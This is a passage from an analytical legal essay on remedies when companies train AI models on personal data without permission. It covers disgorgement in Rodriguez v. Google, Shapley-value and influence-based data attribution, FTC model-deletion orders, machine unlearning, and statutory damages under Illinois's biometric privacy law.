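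He read *In re Facebook* narrowly. He said it allows people who concede they lost nothing to sue for profits, but does not settle what is owed to people who tried to prove a loss and largely failed. He contrasted a case against the financial data company Yodlee, in which the plaintiffs had explained before trial that the company made money from their data in ways that damages might not account for.

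Users who claim damages for the loss of control may therefore give up the profits, while those who claim the profits may have to explain early on why no award of damages could be adequate. Seeborg was right that plaintiffs shouldn't automatically get a second attempt. But damages are based on the users' loss and disgorgement on the company's gain, so an award that fully compensates users can still leave the company with most of its profits. His reasoning makes sense mainly because these plaintiffs had asked for damages so much larger than the profits.

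His other reason was that the estimate of profits was unsound. The plaintiffs had to prove revenue, and Google had to prove any costs to subtract from it. Lasinski estimated the revenue at $4.14 billion. He took Google's American revenue from three advertising products, narrowed it to signed-in users who had turned the switch off, and multiplied the result by the share that Google attributed to "conversions". A conversion happens when an advertisement leads someone to do what the advertiser wants, such as buying a product or installing an app.

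Google's expert explained that the conversion share doesn't measure what Google earns from tracking. If an advertiser spends $100 to promote an app, and $55 of that leads to installations, Google attributes 55% to conversions. But the advertiser spent the $55 before Google tracked anything. Tracking earns money indirectly, by persuading advertisers that their ads work so that they buy more. Seeborg said the plaintiffs should have compared what advertisers spent after seeing reports based on the disputed data with what they would have spent without those reports.

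Some evidence suggested that the difference might be modest. About 80% of advertisers also used outside companies to check their results, and one witness thought they would rely on those companies instead. The plaintiffs replied that the outside companies needed the same data. The parties also disagreed over whether some revenue figures covered the United States or the whole world. Seeborg held that the ambiguity counted against the plaintiffs, who had to prove the revenue.

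Seeborg was right about the conversion share, which is a poor measure of what the data was worth. The comparison he wanted is hard but perhaps not impossible. Apple's 2021 prompt, which let iPhone users refuse tracking, cut off some of the same kind of data, and comparing advertisers' spending before and after it might have given a rough estimate. How rough an estimate a court should accept is open to argument. Under the *Restatement*, claimants must offer a reasonable approximation of the gain, and any uncertainty that remains then counts against the wrongdoer. Seeborg thought these plaintiffs had not offered a reasonable approximation.

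Seeborg also refused to order Google to stop collecting the data, or to delete it and the models built with it. By then Google had changed its notice to tell users that it can collect data not associated with their account whatever their settings. Seeborg accepted that the notice was now accurate, but said that "either way, the user has no say". The verdict has won people compensation and a more accurate notice, but the switch gives them no more control than before.

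In August 2026 Seeborg refused both Google's request to overturn the verdict and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial (MLex, *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case*, 2026). Google had relied on an appeal ruling that cleared Microsoft over similar data collection, but Seeborg replied that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading anyone (Drecksler, *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict*, 2026). "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost," he said (MediaPost, *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google*, 2026). On 21 September Google filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (MediaPost, *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict*, 2026), so the award could still change.

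### Dividing a model's profit among its training data

Courts have long apportioned profits, often roughly. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of 20% of the profits of *Letty Lynton*, a film that MGM had partly copied from a play. Much of the money came from the stars and the studio's name. Expert witnesses had put the play's share at 12% or less, but the lower court chose 20% so that any error would favour the playwrights.

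A film has a handful of ingredients, whereas a language model learns from billions of passages that overlap and reinforce one another. Still, the basic method is the comparison that Seeborg asked for. Economists and engineers call it *leave-one-out*. Let $N$ be all the datasets, and let $v(S)$ be the profit from a model trained on some selection of them, $S$. The contribution of dataset $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

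or the profit with everything minus the profit with everything except $i$.

Suppose the chatbot model uses three datasets: web text, chats from users who allowed training, and chats from the two million who refused. Without web text the model can't write at all and earns nothing. The other invented figures are:

| Datasets used | Profit |
|---|---|
| Web text only | $60 million |
| Web text and refused chats | $82 million |
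| Web text and allowed chats | $90 million |
| All three | $100 million |

Leaving out the refused chats costs the company $10 million, leaving out the allowed chats $18 million, and leaving out the web text all $100 million. These contributions add up to $128 million, more than the $100 million the model earns, because the datasets depend on one another and leave-one-out credits some dollars to more than one of them.

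*Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a joint effort, always add up to the total. Imagine adding the datasets one at a time, and credit each with the profit it adds when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Web text adds | Allowed chats add | Refused chats add |
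|---|---|---|---|
| Web, allowed, refused | $60m | $30m | $10m |
| Web, refused, allowed | $60m | $18m | $22m |
| Allowed, web, refused | $90m | $0 | $10m |
| Allowed, refused, web | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| Refused, web, allowed | $82m | $18m | $0 |
| Refused, allowed, web | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$82m** | **$11m** | **$7m** |

For $n$ datasets the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

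The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to a selection $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the datasets in $S$ come before $i$.

The Shapley figure for the refused chats is $3 million lower because web text gets part of the credit for the profit they produce together. That would be a sensible way to divide the profit among suppliers who had all agreed to contribute. Disgorgement is based on how much the company gained by breaking the rules. That gain is $10 million, the leave-one-out figure, because the company would have had the web text anyway.

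### Why one person's share is almost nothing

Leave-one-out gives far too small a total when a court applies it to one user at a time. Suppose that half a million of the users who refused had complained to the chatbot about late parcels, and that a few thousand such chats are enough to teach a model to handle the subject well. Removing any one user's chats changes almost nothing, because the others teach the same skill, but removing all of them could remove the skill. Each user's leave-one-out share is therefore close to zero, and the two million shares add up to far less than the $10 million the group is worth.

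Training also involves chance, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly. One person's chats usually have a smaller effect than that, so even a company that retrained its model to find that person's share would mostly be measuring noise.

The same thing can happen with groups. Suppose the two million users sued as two classes of a million each, and either class's chats alone would have given the company $9 million of its $10 million gain. Leaving out one class would then reduce the gain by $1 million. If two courts each awarded that amount, the company would pay $2 million and keep $8 million. A court should therefore calculate the gain from all the data the company had no right to use, taken together, and then divide it among the people affected. In the example, each user would get $5 if the court divided the gain equally, and heavy users would get more if it divided by number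 of chats.

Shapley values would also avoid the problem, since people whose chats were interchangeable would get equal shares, and all the shares would add up to the total profit. But an exact calculation requires knowing the profit from every possible selection of data. Three datasets have eight selections, counting the empty one, while thirty have more than a billion, and each would require training a model.

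### What data attribution can measure

Engineers have looked for ways to estimate the effect of training data without retraining, a field called data attribution. Many of its methods build on influence functions. If $m$ is some measure of the model's behaviour, such as how well it predicts a set of test conversations, then removing one training example $z$ out of $n$ changes it by roughly

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

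Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ is its error on the example. The last term describes how the example pushed the parameters during training. $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the data holds them in place, and $\nabla m$ describes how much the behaviour changes when they move. The formula assumes that training has settled at a stable point, which is only loosely true of large models.

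Estimating how training data influences a model now takes much less computation. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only for selected examples. Tyler Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the passages that most influenced an eight-billion-parameter model's answers. The passages that explicitly stated a fact were often not the ones that most influenced whether the model got it right. A lawyer who looked only for chats resembling the model's output would therefore miss much of what the chats contributed.

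Approximate Shapley values also take less computation than they used to. Jiachen Wang and colleagues, in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), add up each example's contribution at every step of a single training run, instead of training many models. They tested this on a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. The company would also have to plan for it before training.

Accuracy is harder to establish. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom note in *MAGIC* (2025) that, for large-scale models, the estimates of existing methods often correlate only weakly with the results of removing the data and retraining. Their own method does much better, but they could check it only on models small enough to train repeatedly. A court considering a very large model would have to trust estimates that nobody can afford to check by retraining.

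Even an accurate estimate would not be enough, because these methods measure effects on a model's predictions, and a court needs a dollar amount. Someone would still have to show how many customers subscribed because the chatbot was slightly better at conversation. The Google plaintiffs failed at this step, and AI companies could similarly argue that customers stayed because of the price, the brand or the phone app.

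The company's own files may be a simpler source of evidence. Developers often decide whether a batch of data is worth using by training small models with and without it. If the chatbot company did this, its records would contain a leave-one-out comparison made before anybody had a reason to slant it. A company that expected to be sued might stop keeping such records, which is one argument for making companies bear the uncertainty.

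### Ten million dollars or six

The comparison so far has been with a model trained without the chats or any substitute. But the company could have bought licensed data with the same effect for $6 million. It would then have made $4 million, so breaking the rules gained it only $6 million.

| | No substitute existed | Licensed data cost $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the company had respected the setting | $0 | $4 million |
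| Profit from using the chats | $10 million | $10 million |
| Gain from the wrong | $10 million | $6 million |
| Gain per user | $5 | $3 |
| Expected payment with a one-in-five chance of liability | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected profit after paying | $8 million | $8.8 million |

With a good substitute, disgorgement is $3 per user, the same as the licence fee. In either column, the company expects to make at least $4 million more by ignoring its users than by respecting them, even if the court measures its gain perfectly.

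The Supreme Court of Canada used this kind of comparison in *Monsanto v Schmeiser* (2004). A farmer had grown canola containing Monsanto's patented gene, which protects the crop from a weedkiller. He had not used the weedkiller, so he earned no more than he would have from ordinary canola, and the court ordered him to pay nothing.

Strictly speaking, $6 million is the better measure of what the chatbot company gained. But the company wants credit for licensed data it chose not to buy, so it should have to prove that data with the same effect was really on sale. This might be difficult, because people talk to a chatbot about their debts and marriages in ways that paid writers of sample conversations don't. American copyright law already works similarly. The copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's revenue, and the infringer must prove its costs and any part of the profit that came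 from something other than the copied work.

The company might also argue that its gain ended when it taught the model not to draw on the chats. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, reject such arguments as a defence to liability. Writing mainly about copyright, they argue that the wrong is complete once the company has copied and trained on the data, even if it later cleans up the model's output. They also think courts may need to strip the company of its gains, because the data's value can remain in the model's parameters. If a company could produce the model it would have had without the chats, it would still owe its past profits but not later ones. Most current unlearning methods don't produce such a model.

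## Making the company delete data and models

A company that makes any of the payments described so far still has its users' data and the model it trained on them. A deletion order requires the company to delete both. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, first issued such an order covering algorithms in 2019, and most examples since then are also FTC orders.

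### What an order covers

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company had applied facial recognition to people who never opted in, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* (2021). Everalbum settled. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, it had to destroy:

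- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, all "face embeddings" (lists of numbers that software uses to recognise a face), except those of users who had expressly agreed to them
- within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users

The company could keep a user's face embeddings if the user consented, but it had to delete the models even if users consented. The phrase "in part" also meant that it had to delete a model no matter how small a share of the training data came from the app.

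The company mostly checks its own compliance. Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had deleted everything. For 20 years the FTC could demand records, interview willing employees and pose as a customer, and it could seek fines if the company broke the order. But the order did not require an outside expert to inspect the company's computers, and a model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

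A company can lose a lot when it has to delete a model. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers who advise companies on AI, point out that a complex model may take years and millions of dollars to build. Companies often train several models on the same data and feed one model's output into another, so a single tainted dataset can force a company to delete a whole group of models.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Ring

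The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used a survey app to collect data on around 50 million Facebook users without their permission. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the company ten days to delete the data and any work derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The company did not contest the case. The order's practical effect was unclear because the company had closed in 2018, as The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* noted.

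Everalbum followed in 2021, and two cases about children's data came next. Kurbo, a weight-management app owned by WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), had collected health information from children as young as eight. Its 2022 settlement required it to destroy algorithms derived from the data and pay a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc. Agree*. In 2023 the FTC obtained a similar order against Edmodo, which ran online classrooms and had used pupils' data for advertising. The order suspended Edmodo's $6 million penalty because the company couldn't pay it. Edmodo had already stopped operating in the United States.

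The order against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, was looser. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covered models built from customers' videos that Ring had collected before March 2018 and that staff had watched and labelled. Ring had to delete only models that it could reasonably identify as built this way, and it could keep a model if its chief executive swore that deletion was "technically infeasible". The limit to identifiable models gives companies a reason to keep poor records, because a company that can't tell which models used the videos has less to delete.

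None of these companies fought its order, so the FTC's power to demand deletion remains largely untested. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the agency could not recover money through its main route to court. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that the FTC can still order deletion, because such an order concerns the company's future conduct and involves no payment. In a review of his article for the online journal Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that the FTC's commissioners may have been developing deletion as a replacement for the monetary powers they had lost.

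### The OkCupid photos

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million of its users' photos, along with location and other details, to Clarifai, an AI company that wanted them to train facial-recognition models. Clarifai did no business with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it. OkCupid's privacy policy prohibited this kind of sharing, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group later tried to conceal it.

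The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) only forbids the two companies from misrepresenting what they do with data and how their privacy controls work. It doesn't require anyone to delete or pay anything, though the case looks like an obvious one for deletion. It also doesn't bind Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. It certified this to the FTC in April 2026 and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not say how many models there were or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that the models may remain in products that other companies licensed or derived from them.

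The FTC may be moving away from ordering deletion. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options were on the table but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Clarifai still had the models when the FTC settled, so deleting them would have solved at least one problem in this case.

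### Why Google kept its models

Private plaintiffs have also asked for deletion. After the jury's verdict in *Rodriguez v. Google*, the users asked Judge Seeborg to stop Google from collecting the disputed data, make it delete what it had, and make it destroy every algorithm, model and service it had created or modified with that data. They also asked for an independent monitor.

An American court grants a permanent order like this only if the plaintiffs face irreparable harm that money can't adequately compensate, and the order is fair to both sides and consistent with the public interest. Seeborg held that the users hadn't shown irreparable harm. He reasoned that Google did wrong by misleading people, and that collecting the data was not illegal in itself. Google had since rewritten its notice to admit the collection, and he thought it unlikely to go back to wording that had cost it more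 than $400 million.

Judge Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that nothing prevents Google from continuing to make money from the data it already has, but held that the users "have already been compensated for that harm". Much of the data's value came from what Google could earn with it, and he saw no reason to think that the jury had counted only past earnings. He said the two sides' dispute over whether deletion was feasible was irrelevant.

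On this reasoning, the damages work as a permanent licence. Google paid once and can keep using data that people had tried to withhold. The price was low for such a licence, since the jury awarded less per device than the plaintiffs' expert had calculated for a single month. A judge could avoid guessing which period an award covers by asking the jury to specify it. If the award covers only the past, the users would have a stronger argument for deletion or further payments.

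Seeborg had better grounds for rejecting the order as too broad. An order covering every service "modified" with the data could have included large parts of Google's advertising business, much of which did not depend on that data.

The chatbot company could do the same after losing in an American court. It could pay the damages, keep the model, and replace its setting with a notice that it may train on any chat. The two million users would then lose control over their future chats as well as their old ones. In Europe a new notice would not be enough by itself, because the GDPR gives people a right to object that doesn't depend on what the company has promised.

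### Why a company should not keep what it took

When the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement, Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted this with earlier settlements, which had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data.

Deletion also avoids the problem of valuing the loss, as Wilf-Townsend acknowledges, because a court doesn't need to know what control is worth to the users or what share of the profit came from their chats. Deletion prevents further harm too, such as a model revealing private details it has memorised.

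As a remedy for loss of control, deletion has an advantage over money because it gives the two million users what they asked for, which was to keep their chats out of the model. An award of money compensates them but leaves the chats' influence in the model.

### A whole model for a small share of its data

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's orders amount to a "no bad bytes" rule. If a company obtained any of the training data unlawfully, it loses the whole model, regardless of where the model's value comes from. The objection is weaker for a face-recognition model built largely from one app's photos than for a large language model, where the unlawful data may be a tiny part of the training data.

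He proposes that courts first ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Even if the share is small, deletion might be justified, depending on how blameworthy the company was, how much hardship each side would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would be enough, such as filtering the model's answers or training it further.

In the chatbot example, the model earns $100 million, of which $10 million depends on the refused chats. His test would probably let the company keep the model if the setting had failed because of a bug, but might not if managers had deliberately ignored it. Deletion could therefore depend on fault, unlike European compensation, which is the same in both cases.

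Kaminski objects that measuring how much of the value came from the unlawful data brings back the difficulty that deletion was supposed to avoid. She has a point, because tracing profit to training data is hard. But a court applying the test would only need to know roughly whether that share was large or small, which is much easier than calculating a sum.

Christina Lee, another law professor, is more concerned about who bears the burden of deletion. Her *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Kaminski reviews alongside Wilf-Townsend's article, separates two reasons for deleting a model. The first is that the company built it with unlawful data, and deletion is meant to strip the company of the benefit. The second is that the model itself is dangerous, and deletion works more like a product recall, which doesn't require the maker to have done anything wrong. The FTC's 2024 order against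 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid involved both, because the company had used facial recognition unfairly and collected data in the process.

Lee points out that one company often collects the data, another trains the model, and many others build products on it. A deletion order can therefore harm the other companies without affecting the one at fault. In the OkCupid case, OkCupid broke its promise but had no models to delete, while Clarifai had the models but was not accused. Making Clarifai delete them would not have penalized OkCupid, and an order against OkCupid alone would have left the models in use.

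Deletion can also hurt ordinary customers. If the chatbot company shut down its model, people who rely on it at work would lose it, including those who willingly let the company train on their chats. Lee notes that product recalls are gentler, because regulators can start with warnings and repairs before they stop sales.

Finally, deletion does not compensate the victims. Kurbo paid a fine, and Edmodo's users received no money. Ring paid $5.8 million for refunds, but the FTC obtained that money in addition to deletion. A user who told a chatbot about an affair, and has worried about it since, may want compensation for the years before the order as well as an end to the company's use of the data.

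### Teaching the model to forget

Machine unlearning looks like a compromise, because the company would remove the chats' influence and keep the rest of the model. A common method continues the training with a changed goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \big[-L_F(\theta) + \lambda L_R(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L_F$ is its error on the data it should forget, $L_R$ is its error on the data it should keep, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $L_R$. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, while the $L_R$ term keeps it good at everything else.

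Unlearning can make a model much less likely to repeat a passage when someone asks for it, but Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found in 2024 that the information usually remains. They applied several unlearning methods to facts that models had learned in training, then briefly retrained the models on some of those facts. The models also recovered other facts that nobody could have guessed from the first set, regaining 88% of their original accuracy on those.

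Unlearning can therefore reduce the risk of a leak, but a court can't rely on it to take back the chatbot company's $10 million gain, which comes from the model's general skill at conversation.

Proving that unlearning worked is also hard. The strict test compares the model with a second one trained without the chats, and a company that had the second model could use it instead of unlearning. In practice, a court would have to rely on weaker tests, such as trying to extract the chats from the model.

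Two other compromises look more promising. If the company used the chats only in fine-tuning, it could go back to a copy of the model saved beforehand and redo the fine-tuning without them, which should cost far less than $40 million. If the chats went into the main training, a court could let the company keep the model until it next trains a new one, and bar it from training the replacement on the chats or the old model's answers. The ban must cover the answers because a new model can learn much of an old one's skill by imitating it. The company should pay the users a fee in the meantime, since otherwise it would benefit from their chats for free until it chose to upgrade.

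### What deletion would cost the chatbot company

The company used the chats instead of buying licensed data for $6 million. If a court makes it delete the model, it has to spend $40 million on retraining, plus $6 million on the licensed data if it wants an equally good model. It then ends up $40 million worse off than if it had respected the setting, almost seven times what it tried to save. Even with a one-in-five chance of liability, the expected cost of retraining is $8 million, which is more than the saving.

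The power to demand deletion would also help users bargain. The company would pay up to $46 million, or $23 per user, to avoid deleting and replacing the model. Users want an average of $15 each to permit the use, so the two sides could reach a deal. A claim for a licence fee gave users no such leverage, because the company would buy other data rather than pay more than $3 per user.

This leverage depends little on how much users mind, though. Even if they would have agreed for $1 each, they could still threaten the company with a $46 million bill. A settlement for the whole group would also override the 200,000 people who want $123 each, unless the company left their chats out. If a regulator obtains the order, as in the FTC cases, users can't bargain with it, because the regulator decides whether to enforce it.

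All this assumes that the order comes quickly. Suppose instead that the model earns its $100 million evenly over four years, and that the company always chooses the cheapest response to the order. Leaving aside the time needed for retraining, the cost depends on when the order arrives:

| Order arrives after | Already earned from the chats | Cheapest response | Cost of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
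| 1 year | $2.5 million | Retrain with licensed data | $46 million |
| 2 years | $5 million | Retrain without a substitute | $45 million |
| 3 years | $7.5 million | Retire the model early | $25 million |
| 4 years | $10 million | Nothing left to retire | $0 |

In practice, deletion orders tend to come late. Cambridge Analytica, the Ever app and Edmodo's American service had all shut down by the time the FTC acted. The order against Ring came more than five years after the company collected the last of the videos, and Clarifai deleted its models more than eleven years after it received the photos. An AI developer that replaces its main model every year or so could have nothing of value left to delete by the time it loses a case.

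Even after a prompt deletion order, a company keeps the customers it won with the better model, the money they paid, and what its engineers learned about which data works. Everalbum closed its photo app in 2020 but continued as Paravision, and was still in business after the FTC announced its order. Deletion therefore works best alongside a payment that covers the period before the order, when the company had full use of data it should not have used.

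## Fixed sums per person set by statute

In 1710 the British Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, usually called the first copyright act. Anyone who held pirated books had to pay a penny for every sheet, half to the Crown and half to whoever sued. Nobody had to work out what the author had lost. Courts still calculate statutory damages this way, multiplying the legislature's sum by the number of victims or violations.

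Legislatures set fixed sums partly because some losses are real but hard to prove. The figures so far for each chatbot user's loss range from $2 to €100, and a judge could defend any of them. Fixed sums also help when a loss is too small to be worth suing over. Hardly anyone hires a lawyer to recover $15, but some people would for $1,000, especially if the law also makes the company pay the lawyer.

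With a fixed sum, courts also do not have to account for the differences between victims that helped to defeat Richard Lloyd's group claim against Google. If a statute awards $1,000 for an unauthorised use, a user who asked for a pancake recipe has the same claim as one who described an illness, and nobody has to read either chat to set the amount.

### Sum, unit, state of mind and discretion

What a company pays depends on the sum, the unit that the court multiplies it by, what the company knew or intended, and how much freedom the judge or jury has to award less. American laws combine these in different ways:

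| Law | Sum | Unit | State of mind | Discretion over the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | $1,000 or $5,000 | Violation (since 2024, repeated scans of the same kind count once per person) | Negligent for $1,000, reckless or intentional for $5,000 | Can award less, or nothing |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | $5,000, or three times the actual loss if that is more | Violation | Intentional, for recording a confidential conversation | None stated in the law |
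| Fair Credit Reporting Act | $100 to $1,000 | Person | Willful | Anywhere in the range |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | $500 | Call or message | None needed | Can triple the sum for willful violations |
| Copyright Act | $750 to $30,000 | Work | None needed | Anywhere in the range, and up to $150,000 for willful copying |

Whether a statute sets damages per call or per person can matter more than the amount. ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products, made about 1.85 million automated calls without proper consent. At the minimum of $500 a call, it owed $925 million. If damages had been set per person, repeat calls to the same number would not have added to the total.

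### A thumbprint at an amusement park

Illinois passed its biometric privacy law in 2008. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint or voiceprint, or scans their face, hand or eye, it must tell them in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue.

The Illinois Supreme Court's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019) decided whether a person must have suffered an injury beyond the violation itself to sue. Stacy Rosenbach had bought her 14-year-old son a season pass to a Six Flags amusement park, which scanned his thumb when he went there on a school trip. According to the complaint, neither of them received a written explanation or signed anything, and the park kept the print although he never went back. An appeal court called this a "technical" violation and said he needed some further injury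 to sue.

The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed. It had held in 1913 that a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights, and the legislature had used the word "aggrieved" in the biometric law instead of requiring actual damage, as the state's consumer fraud law does. The biometric law gives people control over their data by letting them say no. A company that collects the data without asking takes that control away, and the court called the resulting injury "real and significant".

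The court also explained that the fixed sums give companies a strong reason to comply from the start, because they can be liable even if no further harm occurs. The law has no other means of enforcement, and people can't replace a thumbprint after someone misuses it, so waiting for such harm would defeat the law's purpose. The court added that complying should cost companies little.

Illinois courts don't have to decide whether loss of control is the damage or only its cause, because the money is due for the violation itself. The argument about thumbprints applies only partly to chats, since a thumbprint is unique and permanent and most conversations are neither. But a chat's influence on a finished model is also very hard to undo, which is a similar reason to deter the wrong.

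### Each scan or each person

*Rosenbach* did not settle how many violations a company commits when it scans the same finger every day. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use the computers. The company did not seek her consent until 2018, ten years after the law took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), a majority of the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan and transmission to the company's outside vendor gave rise to a separate claim.

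The court split four to three, and White Castle estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion, or about $1.8 million for each of roughly 9,500 workers (Jaworski and Herman, *Each Scan an Accrual*, 2023). The majority thought the law's wording left it no choice and invited the legislature to reconsider. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, a little under $1,000 per worker before lawyers' fees.

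Counting scans is a poor way to measure lost control. An employee loses control over her fingerprint when her employer first takes it without asking. Later scans of the same finger give the company no new information, although each was another chance to ask for her consent.

Illinois amended the law in August 2024. The current text, *740 ILCS 14/20*, allows "at most, one recovery" when a company repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method. Repeated disclosure to the same recipient also counts once. A company could still owe one person several sums, for example if it collected a fingerprint and sent it to two vendors.

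In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the amendment to lawsuits already under way. In one of them, Reginald Clay said that the railway company Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential award at $7.5 million if each scan counted as a separate violation. He can now get at most $5,000 for the scans. State courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, so they could still decide the question differently.

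### Choosing a figure below the maximum

The majority in *Cothron* also said that the legislature had made damages discretionary, a remark that has turned out to matter a great deal. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the majority said this even though the question before the court wasn't about damages.

The remark helped BNSF, another railway. In October 2022 a jury had found that the company recklessly or intentionally broke the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver whose fingerprints it took at its Illinois rail yards. The judge multiplied that number by $5,000 and awarded $228 million. After *Cothron*, he threw out the award and ordered a new trial on the amount, because the full sum was no longer automatic. BNSF settled for $75 million.

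Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA* (2026) explains that the Seventh Circuit also relied on this point in Clay's case, treating the sums in the law as maximums and letting courts award less.

Discretion prevents absurd totals, but it leaves judges to choose a figure, which a fixed sum was meant to avoid. The Illinois law lets them award anything from nothing to $1,000 without giving them a basis for choosing. They could consider how sensitive the data is, what the company earned or how carelessly it acted, but German courts also use a list of factors, and their awards still vary widely.

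After a jury found that Meta had misrepresented its privacy practices, New Mexico asked the judge for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta proposed $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. In October 2026 the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). This was a state's claim over false statements, so the penalty isn't a price per person, but here too the judge had to choose from a very wide range.

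### Apple's faceprints

When a law sets damages of thousands of dollars per violation, a lot of money can depend on a definition. Apple's Photos app groups pictures of the same person in an album by finding the faces in each photo and turning them into faceprints, which are lists of 128 numbers. Users can't uninstall the app. Apple doesn't dispute that it never gave Illinois users notice or got their written consent. It argues that it neither collects nor possesses biometric data, partly because it can't read the encrypted faceprints.

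On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, of a federal court in southern Illinois, rejected most of Apple's request to end the case. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports her view that a company can control data it can't read if it can lock, move or delete the copies on its servers. She removed the claims that rested only on cropped pictures of faces, but didn't find Apple liable. A trial will have to decide whether the 128 numbers are a "scan of face geometry", whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on people's own devices.

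In *Barnett v. Apple*, an Illinois appeal court had earlier ruled for Apple over features that unlock devices with a face or fingerprint (Illinois General Assembly, *2023 Case Report*, 2023). Those features were optional, the data stayed on users' devices, and the court held that Apple didn't possess it. The Photos case is harder for Apple because some of the faceprints reach its servers and because users didn't choose the feature.

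The ruling uses "control" to mean the power to handle data, not the right to decide what happens to it. Apple may have had that power without ever reading a faceprint, and the users say they never got the right to decide.

### Paying with shares in Clearview

Clearview AI copied photos of people from public websites, including social media, and built a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. Several groups of people sued after *The New York Times* reported on the company in January 2020.

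The mediator, a retired judge, said Clearview could not afford a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions". The company was worth about $225 million in January 2024, so claims of $1,000 each from 225,000 of Illinois's more than 12 million residents would have used up its whole value.

The settlement gave the victims the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, to be paid if the company sold itself or went public. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at a company valuation of $225 million. A retired judge who managed the settlement could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

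The agreement would have given each Illinois resident ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Clearview had treated all of them alike, but an Illinois resident would have received ten times as much as someone in Ohio, largely because Illinois law sets fixed sums per person and Ohio has nothing similar.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit overturned the approval of the settlement (*In re Clearview AI*, 2026). Every class representative who had agreed to the settlement lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody had represented only the people who got one share. The lawyers had replaced all eight original representatives after they refused to sign.

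The court accepted payment in Clearview shares because the alternative was probably bankruptcy. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented the two objectors, argued that the deal made victims endorse the activity they had sued over. The victims would also earn more as Clearview grew. The judges gave this argument little weight because the objectors hadn't identified a law that Clearview's current business clearly broke.

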